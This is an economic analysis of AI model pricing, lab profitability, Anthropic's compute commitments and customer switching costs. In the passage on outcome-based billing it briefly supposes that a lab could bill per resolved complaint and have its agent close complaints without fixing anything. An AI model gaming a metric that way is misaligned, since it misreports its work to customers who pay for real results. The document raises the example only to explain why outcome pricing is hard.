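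Nearly all of the price decline Zhu found came from new models. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when important models were released, and companies barely changed the prices of models already on sale. There was no clear decline from January to July 2026. If every company stopped releasing models, the main source of price cuts would disappear, though cheaper inference could still lead to some. Under a technical ceiling, prices would keep falling for longer, because followers would keep releasing cheaper models until they reached the leaders' level.

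### DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's Luna

OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1. In January 2025 DeepSeek began selling a rival model, R1, for $0.55, or 96% less. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* concludes that o1's price reflected market power, since nobody could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. But R1's price shows at most that R1 was cheap to run. o1 may have cost more to run, and DeepSeek may not have made a profit at that price.

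If buyers had considered the two models interchangeable, OpenAI would have had to cut o1's price to about 55 cents or lose nearly all its customers. Instead it released o3-mini within weeks, and by the second quarter of 2025 the study's price for reasoning models was back at $10. Closed labs usually respond to competition by releasing a new model and leaving the old one's price unchanged. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) that companies changed a closed model's price in only 1.8% of weeks, compared with 5.5% for open models. Weighted by usage, the figures are 0.9% and 10.5%. New closed models also tend to launch at the price of the models they replace, as Claude 4 Sonnet did.

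OpenAI broke with this habit on 30 July 2026, three weeks after it launched GPT-5.6 in three sizes. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), it cut the price of Luna, the smallest, by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. It cut the price of the middle model, Terra, by 20% and left the flagship, Sol, at $5 and $30. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that price cuts often come months after a launch, and that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put OpenAI and Anthropic under more pressure to justify their prices.

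OpenAI cut prices again on 22 September, when it released GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents and 50 cents. The price of its smallest model had fallen by about 90% in under three months, while the model had improved. GPT-6 Sol cost less than half as much as its predecessor, at $2 and $10. But Sol was by then a mid-priced model, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026), because OpenAI had released a more powerful flagship, Astra, earlier that month. Both times, OpenAI made its deepest cuts on models that were not its best.

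OpenAI presented the July cut as passing on savings from greater efficiency, but the savings it quantified are much smaller than the cut. It said rewriting low-level software had helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%, and other experiments had made generating tokens more than 15% more efficient. Even if both gains applied to Luna and came after its launch, they would reduce its cost by only about 30%. If OpenAI saved nothing more and Luna still covers its costs, the launch price was at least 3.5 times the cost of serving it, and OpenAI gave up at least four-fifths of its profit on each token. OpenAI may have made other savings, or it may now sell Luna at a loss.

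*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because the frontier labs' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. Luna fits that argument, and so does the collapse in the share of price points at which an open model was the best buy between June and October 2026. But a lab that competes with open models by cutting its prices by 90% protects its market share far better than its margins. This defence also works only while the lab keeps releasing new models.

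### What buyers switch between

Demirer, Fradkin and two others studied records from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. They found that an open model cost about 90% less than a closed one with the same score on Artificial Analysis's index. Yet open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. (The paper's introduction says the share stayed below 30%, but its later figures contradict this.) Open models reached 56% on Vercel's gateway in August 2026, but Vercel has a different group of customers, so the OpenRouter and Vercel figures don't form a trend.

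Most buyers were not paying for the best closed model either, and for many jobs a model well below the frontier seems to be good enough. In December 2025 the leading model scored above 0.7 on the index, while about nine-tenths of tokens came from models that scored 0.6 or less. The models people used for programming scored 0.51 on average, and those for translation 0.32. People paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation and 17 cents for translation.

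Buyers also change models readily. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens, and none of them had existed in February. But when Anthropic released a new version of Claude Sonnet, most of its usage came from the previous Sonnet. Two other popular new models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, grew without immediately taking much usage from other models. Fradkin (2025) found a similar pattern earlier that year in *Demand for LLMs*, with some new models taking users from rivals and others attracting new users.

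If models were interchangeable, a better or cheaper newcomer should take customers from every other company. Sonnet's customers seem instead to have moved from older versions of Sonnet to newer ones. The evidence is not conclusive, because OpenRouter publishes mainly totals, which don't show who switched. Its traffic has also grown quickly. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an increase from 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. In a market growing that fast, a newcomer can win customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival, even as the rival's usage rises.

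The widely quoted claim that 81% of enterprises use three or more model families comes from *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026). Wang, Kahl and Xu work at a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. An outside company surveyed executives at 100 large firms for them but did not choose the firms at random. The 81%, up from 68% less than a year earlier, includes firms that were only testing a model. Anthropic's models, for instance, were in production at 44% of the firms, but in production or testing at more than 63%.

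Other sources also report that using several suppliers is common. Okta, which manages companies' logins, found that most of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform by June 2026. That count excludes models they reached through cloud companies or gateways. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* quotes a contributor who says about 70% of teams run three or more models, though the contributor's company sells access to hundreds of models.

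How much firms use each model matters more than how many they have tried. In the Azure data, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most of those firms sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues take as a sign of experimenting. Azure did not offer Anthropic's or Google's models at the time, so a firm that used Claude through another company would appear to rely on OpenAI alone. Firms' usage is therefore probably less concentrated than the data suggest, but it is unlikely that most firms rely equally on three suppliers.

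Buying from several suppliers does not show that their models are interchangeable, either. A firm may use three models so that it can threaten to drop any one of them, or because each is best at a different job. a16z (2025) found that firms used several models partly to avoid depending on one vendor, but mainly because the models performed differently in different uses. In its 2026 survey, OpenAI led in general chatbots and customer support, and Anthropic led in software development and data analysis.

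Large firms have nevertheless changed which labs they use. SaaStr, a website about the software business, reports a survey of about 500 enterprises by Enterprise Technology Research. The share using Claude and planning to continue rose from 21% to 48% in the year to March 2026, while OpenAI's fell from a peak of 62% to 56%. The researchers attributed much of this to coding assistants. Claude is one of the more expensive models, so these firms evidently did not choose it to save money. A lab can lose its lead in this market quite quickly, but so far labs have lost more share to better models than to cheaper ones.

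### Why does the money stay with closed models?

Nagle and Yue found that closed models took about 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter. Company revenues show a similar gap. Epoch AI's figures, which Stewart reproduces, put annualised revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI and about $11 billion for six leading Chinese labs combined.

Neither source covers the whole market. Nagle and Yue (2025) report in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that their OpenRouter data represent just under 1% of it. The labs' revenue covers far more, but it leaves out what other companies earn by hosting open models, and firms that run a downloaded model on their own machines may pay its maker nothing. Patience says that labs calculate annualised revenue in different ways, and puts OpenAI's closer to $50 billion. Panels that track company card payments also miss some spending,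 since large firms often pay by invoice or buy models through a cloud contract.

Different sources show different labs in the lead. OpenAI received about 56% of spending by the large firms in a16z's survey, while Anthropic received 65% of spending on Vercel's gateway six months later. But no plausible correction to these figures would bring open models' share of spending close to their share of tokens.

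If a lab stops improving, customers who pay for better results will leave once a rival catches up, but those who pay out of trust or habit might stay for years.

Buyers who pay more for a model do so largely because it gives better results on difficult work. Programmers choose more capable models than any other group on OpenRouter, even though programming uses so many tokens that they have more reason than most to economise. In a16z's survey, 75% of Anthropic's customers had one of its two newest models in production, and few used its older, cheaper ones. The gap between open and closed models on private tests also suggests that buyers are paying for an advantage that doesn't show up in public benchmark scores.

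Comparing companies that host the same open models is one way to check whether quality explains everything. Since the models are identical, a customer should choose the cheapest host unless another is faster or more reliable. Demirer and colleagues found that prices for the same open model varied widely between hosts. Of the differences they measured, only the speed of producing text had a statistically significant link to price. Their best estimate is that a host that cuts its price by 10% sells only slightly more than 10% more tokens, whereas in Bertrand's model it would take every customer.

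That estimate can't be right over long periods. If a 10% price cut brings 11% more sales, a host would maximize its profit with a margin of about 91% of its price, which is hard to believe when some models have more than 20 hosts. The estimate relies on changes from one day to the next, and many customers probably take longer to notice a lower price. The listed prices also don't show how much each host sells, so the most expensive hosts may have hardly any customers. Still, many buyers don't seem to look very hard for the lowest price, even when quality can't be the reason.

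Firms may not bother to switch to cheaper models because models are a small part of their costs. The firms in a16z's survey spent an average of about $7 million a year on language models, and 88% of them had revenue above $1 billion. A firm with $1 billion in revenue and average spending would spend 0.7% of its revenue on models. Replacing them all with open models at a tenth of the price would save 0.63% of revenue, or $6.3 million, but the firm would lose money if worse results cost it more than that. Executives in the survey also said that the full costs of using open and closed models were converging, so the real saving may be much smaller than the difference in token prices.

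But $6.3 million would pay for about thirty engineers at $200,000 each, enough to make a large firm look into it. The firms also expected their spending to grow by 65% in 2026, to about $11.6 million. Small bills therefore protect the labs only temporarily, and that protection weakens as the labs sell more.

Trust probably plays a part too. More than a third of the firms in the survey preferred closed models, citing the pace of improvement, a shortage of AI staff and data security. About 80% were comfortable buying directly from the labs, up from about 40% in March 2024. A firm can run an open model on its own machines without sending its data to anybody, so the firms that cited security may trust a lab's security more than their own, or distrust models made in China. But most firms did not express a preference for closed models, so trust alone can't account for a 96% share of revenue.

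Habit is easiest to see among OpenAI's customers. When a16z surveyed them, only 46% had OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.2, in production, and many kept older models because those worked well enough. A lab that stopped improving could probably keep customers like these for a while. But these customers also need the best model least, and since July 2026 they have been able to buy a capable one for 20 cents per million input tokens or less.

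## Would a lab that stopped training make money?

A lab that stopped training might become very profitable for a while, because it would no longer pay for the next model and its customers would not all leave at once. Anthropic's accounts suggest that its models earn more than they cost to develop. But the company has agreed to buy far more computing power than its present customers need, and it would have to pay for much of it even if it never trained another model.

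### Counting profit model by model

According to The Decoder, Amodei said in 2025 that "every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year." He called inference "already fairly profitable" and said the largest cost was training the next generation of models. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, makes much the same claim.

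Both halves of Amodei's sentence can be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lab's first model costs $1 billion to train, and each later model costs five times as much as the one before. Each model goes on sale the year after it is trained. Before the next one replaces it, it earns twice its training cost, after subtracting the cost of inference.

| Year | Earned by the model on sale | Spent on training the next | Company's result |
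|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $1bn | −$1bn |
| 2 | $2bn | $5bn | −$3bn |
| 3 | $10bn | $25bn | −$15bn |
| 4, if it trains again | $50bn | $125bn | −$75bn |
| 4, if it stops | $50bn | $0 | +$50bn |

Each model brings in twice what it cost, but the lab's losses grow each year until it stops training new ones. The last row assumes that customers pay as much for the final model as they would if the lab were still competing. This is safe to assume only if no rival releases an equally good model that year.

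Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes Amodei on two ways the cycle could end. If labs reach a size beyond which they can't usefully grow, spending on training levels off and they have a "large, very profitable business". If models instead stop getting better, the labs lose what they spent on the last round of training, but only once. Both endings are versions of a technical ceiling, and neither describes a lab that stops training while its rivals continue.

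### Did GPT-5 earn back its development?

Sevilla and colleagues checked the claim against GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. OpenAI doesn't publish results for single models, so they treated everything the company sold in those four months as one bundle. They estimate that it brought in $6 billion and cost about $4 billion in inference, a gross margin of about 30%. Staff, marketing and administration used up roughly the remaining $2 billion. OpenAI had also agreed to give Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, so the bundle probably lost money before any research costs.

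Research cost much more than the bundle earned. Sevilla and colleagues counted only OpenAI's research and development spending in the four months between its previous major release, o3, and GPT-5, which they think was about $5 billion. The $2 billion of gross profit covered less than half of that. At $500 million a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to cover it all, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

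The $5 billion is a rough measure of what the research behind GPT-5 cost. Some of it must have paid for projects that had little to do with GPT-5, while GPT-5 also drew on earlier reasoning models whose costs the estimate leaves out. But research would have had to cost less than half as much for GPT-5 to break even in time, so the result doesn't depend on the exact figure.

The margin is low partly because OpenAI chooses to serve people who pay nothing. Sevilla and colleagues report that these users accounted for 40% to 50% of its inference spending. Without them, the gross margin on paying customers would have been roughly 60% to 67%. A lab that stopped training could save this money by closing its free service, though it would lose people who might later have subscribed or looked at advertisements.

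### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus required before it can sell shares to the American public, was filed on 26 October and amended in November. It gave outsiders their first detailed look at the company's finances. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year. Computing cost about $9 billion. Third-quarter revenue was just under $17.0 billion.

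| 2026 | Revenue | Computing cost | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7bn | about $3.4bn | −$1.7bn |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | +$1.0bn |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | nearly $10bn | −$0.6bn |

Anthropic's much larger net loss, $104 billion over the nine months, is almost useless for judging the business. Most of it came from accounting rules that count as a cost any rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

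Anthropic's accounts almost separate the cost of inference from the cost of training. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half and research and development cost $9.7 billion. The research figure probably includes salaries and other costs, although Kahn describes it as computing and infrastructure, because the two figures together exceed the total computing bill of about $9 billion. Subtracting both from total expenses leaves about $4.9 billion for sales, administration and everything else.

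If Anthropic had done no research in those six months and had sold just as much, it would have made an operating profit of about $9 billion. That is the best evidence for Amodei's claim. The claim also seems to hold when research costs are compared with later sales. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic projected in December 2025 that it would lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies total costs of about $9.7 billion. Revenue less the cost of serving customers came to $13.9 billion in the first half of 2026, which more than covered everything Anthropic had spent the year before. This comparison slightly favors Anthropic, because some of the models it was selling came out in 2026 and part of their cost belongs to that year.

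Anthropic's gross margin is less certain than its profit. The $2.4 billion cost of serving customers implies a margin of 85%, far above the roughly 40% that Anthropic had projected in December, but that cost may leave out some of the computing behind free use. If the whole $9 billion computing bill had gone on serving customers, the margin would have been 45%, so the true figure should lie somewhere between. thomaaaskirk's *Unit economics vs. the singularity* cites estimates of 70%, which seems a reasonable middle value.

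The third quarter was less encouraging. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter, after growing 144% in the second quarter. Anthropic made an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Computing power rented at short notice costs much more than capacity ordered years ahead. Anthropic would have made a profit without the donation charges, but its revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to about $1.70, and price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter.

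Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects the slower growth with a period when users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and OpenAI's rival model, Astra, was strong. If he is right, falling behind even briefly affects sales within a quarter. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, suggests another possible explanation, that demand for products such as Claude Code is nearing saturation. The two explanations have opposite implications for a lab thinking of stopping training, because a better model would help if the lab had fallen behind its rivals but perhaps not if demand were nearly saturated.

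The figures for OpenAI are rougher. Sevilla and colleagues put its 2025 revenue at about $13.1 billion, inference costs at $8.8 billion and research costs at $15 billion, so gross profit covered less than a third of the research. OpenAI spent about $1.80 on inference and research for every dollar of revenue. Its revenue has since grown to an annual rate of $40 billion to $50 billion, so the ratio may be quite different now.

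### How much has Anthropic promised to spend?

Labs have to buy computing power before they know the demand for it. Ma (2026) quotes Amodei on why Anthropic had not ordered even more. If he had bought the computing power for mid-2027 and AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses" arrived in mid-2028, he said, "You go bankrupt." He has also said that Anthropic plans for a scenario in which demand is lower than in about nine-tenths of its forecasts.

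Published totals for what Anthropic has agreed to buy range from about $440 billion to $900 billion, mainly because they cover different contracts as of different dates.

*Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (KSL, 2026), a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus, gives the total that is easiest to break down. The $518 billion consists of $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for leases of Broadcom equipment, up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI and about $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. The first four items come to about $414 billion, or 80% of the total, which is the share Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic can cancel most of the xAI deal with 90 days' notice.

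Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, totals seven contracts in the October filing at $630 billion. He says 70% of that is non-cancellable, which gives $441 billion. Kahn counts $475 billion of cloud computing, or up to $750 billion if leased chips are included. Mowshowitz's total is roughly $800 billion, probably because it includes leases that had not yet begun. Global Data Center Hub, in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), reports that Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of these leases by the end of June, and adding them to Kahn's $475 billion gives $796 billion.

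| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $441bn | The non-cancellable part of seven contracts | Tully |
| $475bn | Purchases of cloud computing | Kahn |
| $518bn | Six partners, in the confidential draft | KSL |
| $630bn | Seven contracts, including those Anthropic can cancel | Tully |
| About $800bn | Probably cloud purchases plus leases not yet begun | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4bn | All purchases and leases, as of 2 November | Rijo |

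An amendment on 10 November raised the last figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

At least about $440 billion looks firm. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) finds that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Adding the Broadcom leases from the draft gives $437 billion, very close to Tully's figure. The true amount is probably higher because Anthropic has signed other leases and some of its electricity agreements run for twenty years.

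EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of the $518 billion falls due by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic would therefore owe an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, while its third-quarter revenue, annualised, is $68 billion. That revenue would cover the payments if they were spread evenly over ten years, at about $52 billion a year. Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they deliver the capacity, so delays in construction would postpone some of the payments.

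Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less. Kahn reports that most of them pay for what they use and can leave with little or no notice. As of June, they had contracted to buy about $10.8 billion of future services, which is less than two months' revenue at the third quarter's rate.

### A lab that ends training

Suppose a lab with Anthropic's third-quarter sales and contracts had stopped training at the end of September 2026. Until a rival sells an equally good model at close to cost, which can be called parity, the lab earns

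$$\text{profit before parity} = \text{monthly revenue} \times \text{gross margin} \times \text{months of lead}$$

Revenue of $17.0 billion a quarter is $5.65 billion a month. With a gross margin of 70%, the lab makes about $4.0 billion a month. The rest of the example needs some further assumptions:

- After parity, the price falls steadily to the cost of inference over six months. Roodman's figure of 47% a quarter implies that a price takes just under six months to fall by 70%. The lab earns as much during this decline as in three months at its full margin.
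- The lab sells the same amount throughout, and after the decline it sells at cost.
- Sales staff, administration and upkeep cost $1 billion a month. Anthropic spent about $0.8 billion a month on such things in the first half.
- The calculation covers two years.

The results depend heavily on what the lab can do with its training chips. The first column below assumes that it can hand back any computing power it doesn't need, or rent it out at the price it pays. The second assumes that it must pay $52 billion a year whatever happens, and the third uses the payment schedule in the prospectus, with nothing cancelled.

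| Months of lead | Lab sheds its unused chips | Lab owes $52bn a year | Lab owes the scheduled amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (an immediate price war) | −$12bn | −$75bn | −$159bn |
| 4 | +$4bn | −$59bn | −$144bn |
| 7 | +$16bn | −$47bn | −$132bn |
| 14 | +$43bn | −$20bn | −$104bn |

With a seven-month lead, for example, the lab earns seven months of full profit and the equivalent of three more during the decline, or $39.6 billion. Subtracting $24 billion in other running costs leaves $15.6 billion. Under the payment schedule, the lab owes $188 billion for computing over the two years but needs only $41 billion of it to serve its customers. Paying for the other $147 billion results in a loss of $132 billion.

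People who imagine a lab that stops training and collects its profits usually picture something like the first column. In that column, the lead and the gross margin determine the result. With a seven-month lead, the lab would be left with about $1 billion at a 45% gross margin and $24 billion at 85%.

In the other columns, the gross margin makes no difference until parity. Let $R$ be monthly revenue, $m$ the gross margin and $C$ the monthly amount the lab owes for computing. The lab's gross profit is $mR$ and its unused computing costs $C - (1-m)R$, so before other expenses it has

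$$mR - \big[\,C - (1-m)R\,\big] = R - C$$

A chip costs the lab the same whether it serves a customer or sits idle. At the scheduled rate for the first year, the monthly computing cost $C$ is $5.9 billion, which exceeds monthly revenue of $5.65 billion. On these assumptions, the lab loses about $1.2 billion a month once its other costs are included, even while it still has the best model on the market. Ten more months of lead are worth $40 billion, far less than the $147 billion cost of unused computing.

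Anthropic might have made a $9 billion profit in the first half of 2026 without research, but that figure overstates what it would gain by stopping research now. Much of the cost of research is for chips, and the company has already agreed to pay for many more of them.

The example is too pessimistic in holding sales constant, since Anthropic's grew by 47% in the latest quarter. Williams thinks the company's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for its contracts, and the example gives a similar figure. If customers used all the capacity the lab has to pay for in the first year, and the lab made a 70% margin, its revenue would be about $236 billion a year, three and a half times what it is now. Just to cover that year's computing and running costs, it would need about $83 billion, or 22% more than its present revenue.

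### Under a technical ceiling

If no lab can improve its best model, open-weight developers would take roughly seven to fourteen months to match the leaders' scores at recent rates, so the last two rows of the table apply. That is long enough for sales growth to make a difference. In the table below, the scheduled payments and the fourteen-month lead stay the same, but sales grow until open-weight models catch up.

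| Growth in sales until parity | Result over two years |
|---|---|
| None | −$104bn |
| 20% a quarter | about −$23bn |
| 47% a quarter | about +$170bn |

Amodei's "large, very profitable business" is therefore possible if firms keep finding new uses for a model that has stopped improving. If the lab's sales kept growing 47% a quarter for fourteen months, they would rise sixfold, to about $400 billion a year, but Anthropic tells investors to expect slower growth.

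The ceiling case also assumes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models are already about equally good, don't undercut each other. If they do, a lead of seven or fourteen months over the open developers won't protect their margins. Each would have idle training chips that it must pay for anyway, so it would gain from any sale above the cost of power. If one of them began a price war immediately, the top row of the table would apply. OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of its smallest model suggests this is a real possibility, although it has been much slower to cut the price of its best one.

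### In a lone stop

A lab that stops alone has perhaps four months before other frontier labs overtake it, which is too short for growth to prevent a loss. Even if its sales kept growing by 47% a quarter until then, it would lose about $108 billion over two years, including the scheduled payments. The assumption that customers stay and pay the cost of inference is also generous, because rivals would keep releasing models that were better and cheaper to run. If every customer left once the price reached the cost of inference, the loss without growth would rise by $24 billion, to about $167 billion.

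thomaaaskirk reaches a similar conclusion without the contracts, arguing that because customers can switch so easily, a lab without the cheapest model has to have the best one. The first column of the table suggests that even a lab free of its contracts would make only about $4 billion in two years, less than a month and a half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue divided evenly.

However, a lab that stopped alone could get rid of its chips much more easily, because its rivals would still be racing to train new models, and Anthropic's accounts show that computing power at short notice costs far more than capacity ordered years ahead. If the lab's contracts allowed it to rent out all $147 billion of its unused computing for 20% more than it pays, it would make $29 billion, slightly more than the $28 billion of gross profit from its model. Under a ceiling, every lab would be trying to rent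 out training chips at once, and the price might well fall below what they had agreed to pay.

A lab could also survive for some time on its savings. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The total of about $228 billion would cover the loss in any row of the table for two years. But the payments average $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, so a lab selling an outdated model at cost would spend the remainder in about another year.

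## Can labs make it costly for customers to leave?

A lab whose model is no better than its rivals' can still charge more than they do if leaving would be expensive for its customers. Makers of business software have earned high margins this way for decades, and the labs are trying to copy them. Most of what the labs have done so far makes leaving only slightly harder. They also have to compete to win customers before they can lock them in, and that competition can use up much of the profit they would earn later.

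### Cheap at first, expensive later

Klemperer (2005) explains in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* that customers face switching costs when they would have to repeat an investment, such as learning to use a computer program, with a new supplier.

Suppose two labs have identical models, and each can serve a firm for two years at a cost of $100,000 a year. During the first year the firm connects one lab's product to its files and trains its staff, and it would have to spend $30,000 to do this again with the other lab. In the second year the other lab can offer to serve the firm at cost, so the first lab can charge just under $130,000 and still keep the firm. Both labs know this in advance, so each is willing to lose up to $30,000 in the first year to win the firm, and they bid the first-year price down to $70,000.

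| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of serving the firm | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Price without a switching cost | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Price with a switching cost of $30,000 | $70,000 | $130,000 | $200,000 |
| Lab's profit with the switching cost | −$30,000 | +$30,000 | $0 |

In the second year, the lab has a 23% margin and a customer that can't easily leave. But over the two years combined, the lab makes no profit, and the customer pays the same total as it would have without lock-in.

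The early discount returns the whole later profit to the customer only if at least two labs can afford it. If only one could raise the $30,000, it could win the firm's business at just under $100,000 and keep nearly all of the later profit. Kshirsagar and Chen raise a similar concern. They argue that coalitions of cloud companies and labs can price aggressively while firms are choosing suppliers, and that switching costs will then keep those firms from leaving even after models become commodities and better alternatives appear.

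Economists mostly expect sellers to keep some of the gain. *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) found that locked-in customers can allow competing firms to charge as much as a cartel would, though firms compete hard for market share early on to win those later profits. *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) showed that prices may be higher both early and later than they would be without switching costs, because customers who expect high prices later are harder to tempt with an early discount. By 2005, Klemperer thought most models pointed to higher profits, but he knew of little convincing evidence from real markets.

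Beggs and Klemperer (1992), in *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs*, studied a market that never ends, in which new customers keep arriving and some old ones leave. Prices and profits were again higher with switching costs. A seller that has to charge everyone the same price must choose between charging its old customers a high price and winning new ones. Say a lab has 400 firms like the one above, each paying $130,000, which gives it a profit of $12 million a year. A hundred new firms enter the market, and a newcomer offers them service at $70,000. To match that offer, the lab would have to cut the price for its old customers too and lose $12 million a year on them, so it lets the newcomer have the new firms. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect, and it makes large market shares shrink and small ones grow.

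Use of AI has been growing so fast that many of next year's buyers are not yet tied to any lab. Labs therefore have a reason to keep prices low now, and newcomers can grow without taking customers from other labs. Labs would probably raise prices only once growth slowed, so low prices in 2026 don't show that lock-in will fail.

### How strong would the lock-in have to be?

A switching cost adds to the highest price a frontier lab can charge. With $v_f$ and $v_r$ as the worth of the lab's model and its best rival, and $c_r$ as the rival's running cost, the limit becomes

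$$p = c_r + (v_f - v_r) + s$$

where $s$ is the switching cost spread over all the work the customer still expects to buy. Under a technical ceiling, the difference in worth shrinks to zero and $s$ is the whole margin. In a lone stop, the difference turns negative and keeps growing, so it eventually outweighs any fixed switching cost.

A customer pays the cost of switching labs only once, so that cost is spread over the time it stays with the new lab. If a firm spends $1 million a year with one lab and a rival would do the same work for $600,000, a $300,000 migration pays for itself in nine months.

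The lab in the earlier example, which stopped training with Anthropic's third-quarter sales, sold its services at cost for about $1.7 billion a month after rivals caught up. If switching costs let it charge 20% more than its rivals, it would earn about $340 million a month, a third of what it spends on staff and administration. It would need to charge about 60% more to cover those expenses. To also pay for all its computing commitments, which average $117 billion a year from October 2027, it would have to charge more than six times its rivals' price if it sold the same amount. Ordinary lock-in could keep a much smaller company in business, but it would not be enough for one with commitments this large unless customers also bought much more.

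### From selling models to selling products

Narayanan and Kapur think the labs will escape thin margins by moving "up the stack", from selling tokens to selling products and services that customers build their work around. The first step is a finished product such as ChatGPT or Claude Code. The next is software with AI at its centre, which would compete with the systems where companies keep their records. Labs also send engineers to redesign a customer's work. The highest step is the "digital worker", an agent that a company treats as an employee.

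Digital workers could be very lucrative because companies would pay for them out of their wage bills, which are far larger than their technology budgets. Narayanan and Kapur suggest that Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, may be the first such product from a major lab. An agent that worked with every team would learn things about the company that nobody had written down. If the company had no way to transfer that knowledge, they say, the agent would become an employee that "effectively cannot be fired". They expect companies to resist this idea more than any other because the agent would be so hard to replace.

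A lab with that much power over its customers could try to charge for results. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has said that revenue should "scale with the value of intelligence". Narayanan and Kapur doubt this will happen soon, because labs can't yet measure most results well enough to bill for them. For example, if a lab charged for each customer complaint its agent resolved, the client could pack several complaints into one, and the lab could close complaints without fixing anything.

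Labs have precedents for both success and failure. IBM became a services company as computers turned into a commodity, and eventually sold its PC business to Lenovo. Telephone companies tried just as hard to do more than carry other firms' data, but failed.

Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, forecasts a market with two tiers. In the upper tier, OpenAI, Anthropic and perhaps Google sell tightly integrated products to people whose work depends on having the best agent. He would pay $2,000 a month for today's tools, and expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to be worth $2 trillion to $10 trillion in five to ten years. In the lower tier, many companies adapt, host and sell open models at commodity prices. He expects this tier to be worth more in total, but divided among far more companies. He also thinks the labs' API businesses will decline as they hold back their best models to save computing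 power, prevent distillation and concentrate on more profitable uses.

Lambert's upper tier depends on the labs still having something better to sell. If benchmark scores stop rising, he expects the labs to compete by improving speed and efficiency instead, which is also technical progress. In his forecast, switching costs would also partly hurt the labs. He thinks a typical company will find an open model good enough for a task and then keep it, because setting up a replacement is expensive.

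### What keeps a customer in place today?

The most personal reason to stay with an assistant is its memory of the user. An assistant that has answered someone's questions for years has information about their preferences, projects and family. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that leaving such an assistant is hard for psychological as well as practical reasons, especially for people who have confided in it. The paper proposes this effect but does not measure it. It also predicts that the effect will be weaker if people have the right to take their data with them. Even without that right, someone could ask an assistant to write down what it has remembered about them and paste the answer into a rival assistant.

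Moving a single conversation to a rival costs very little. Labs cache a processed copy of recent text and charge less to reuse it. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model on a laptop took 48 seconds to process 65,536 tokens from scratch and a fifth of a second to reuse them. Sending a long conversation to a rival costs 12 to 25 times the first supplier's cached price, but the customer pays that only once because the rival then caches its own copy. At $5 per million input tokens, OpenAI's July price for GPT-5.6 Sol, sending those 65,536 tokens costs about 33 cents. After allowing for the value of the cache, the paper found no other switching cost in the prices.

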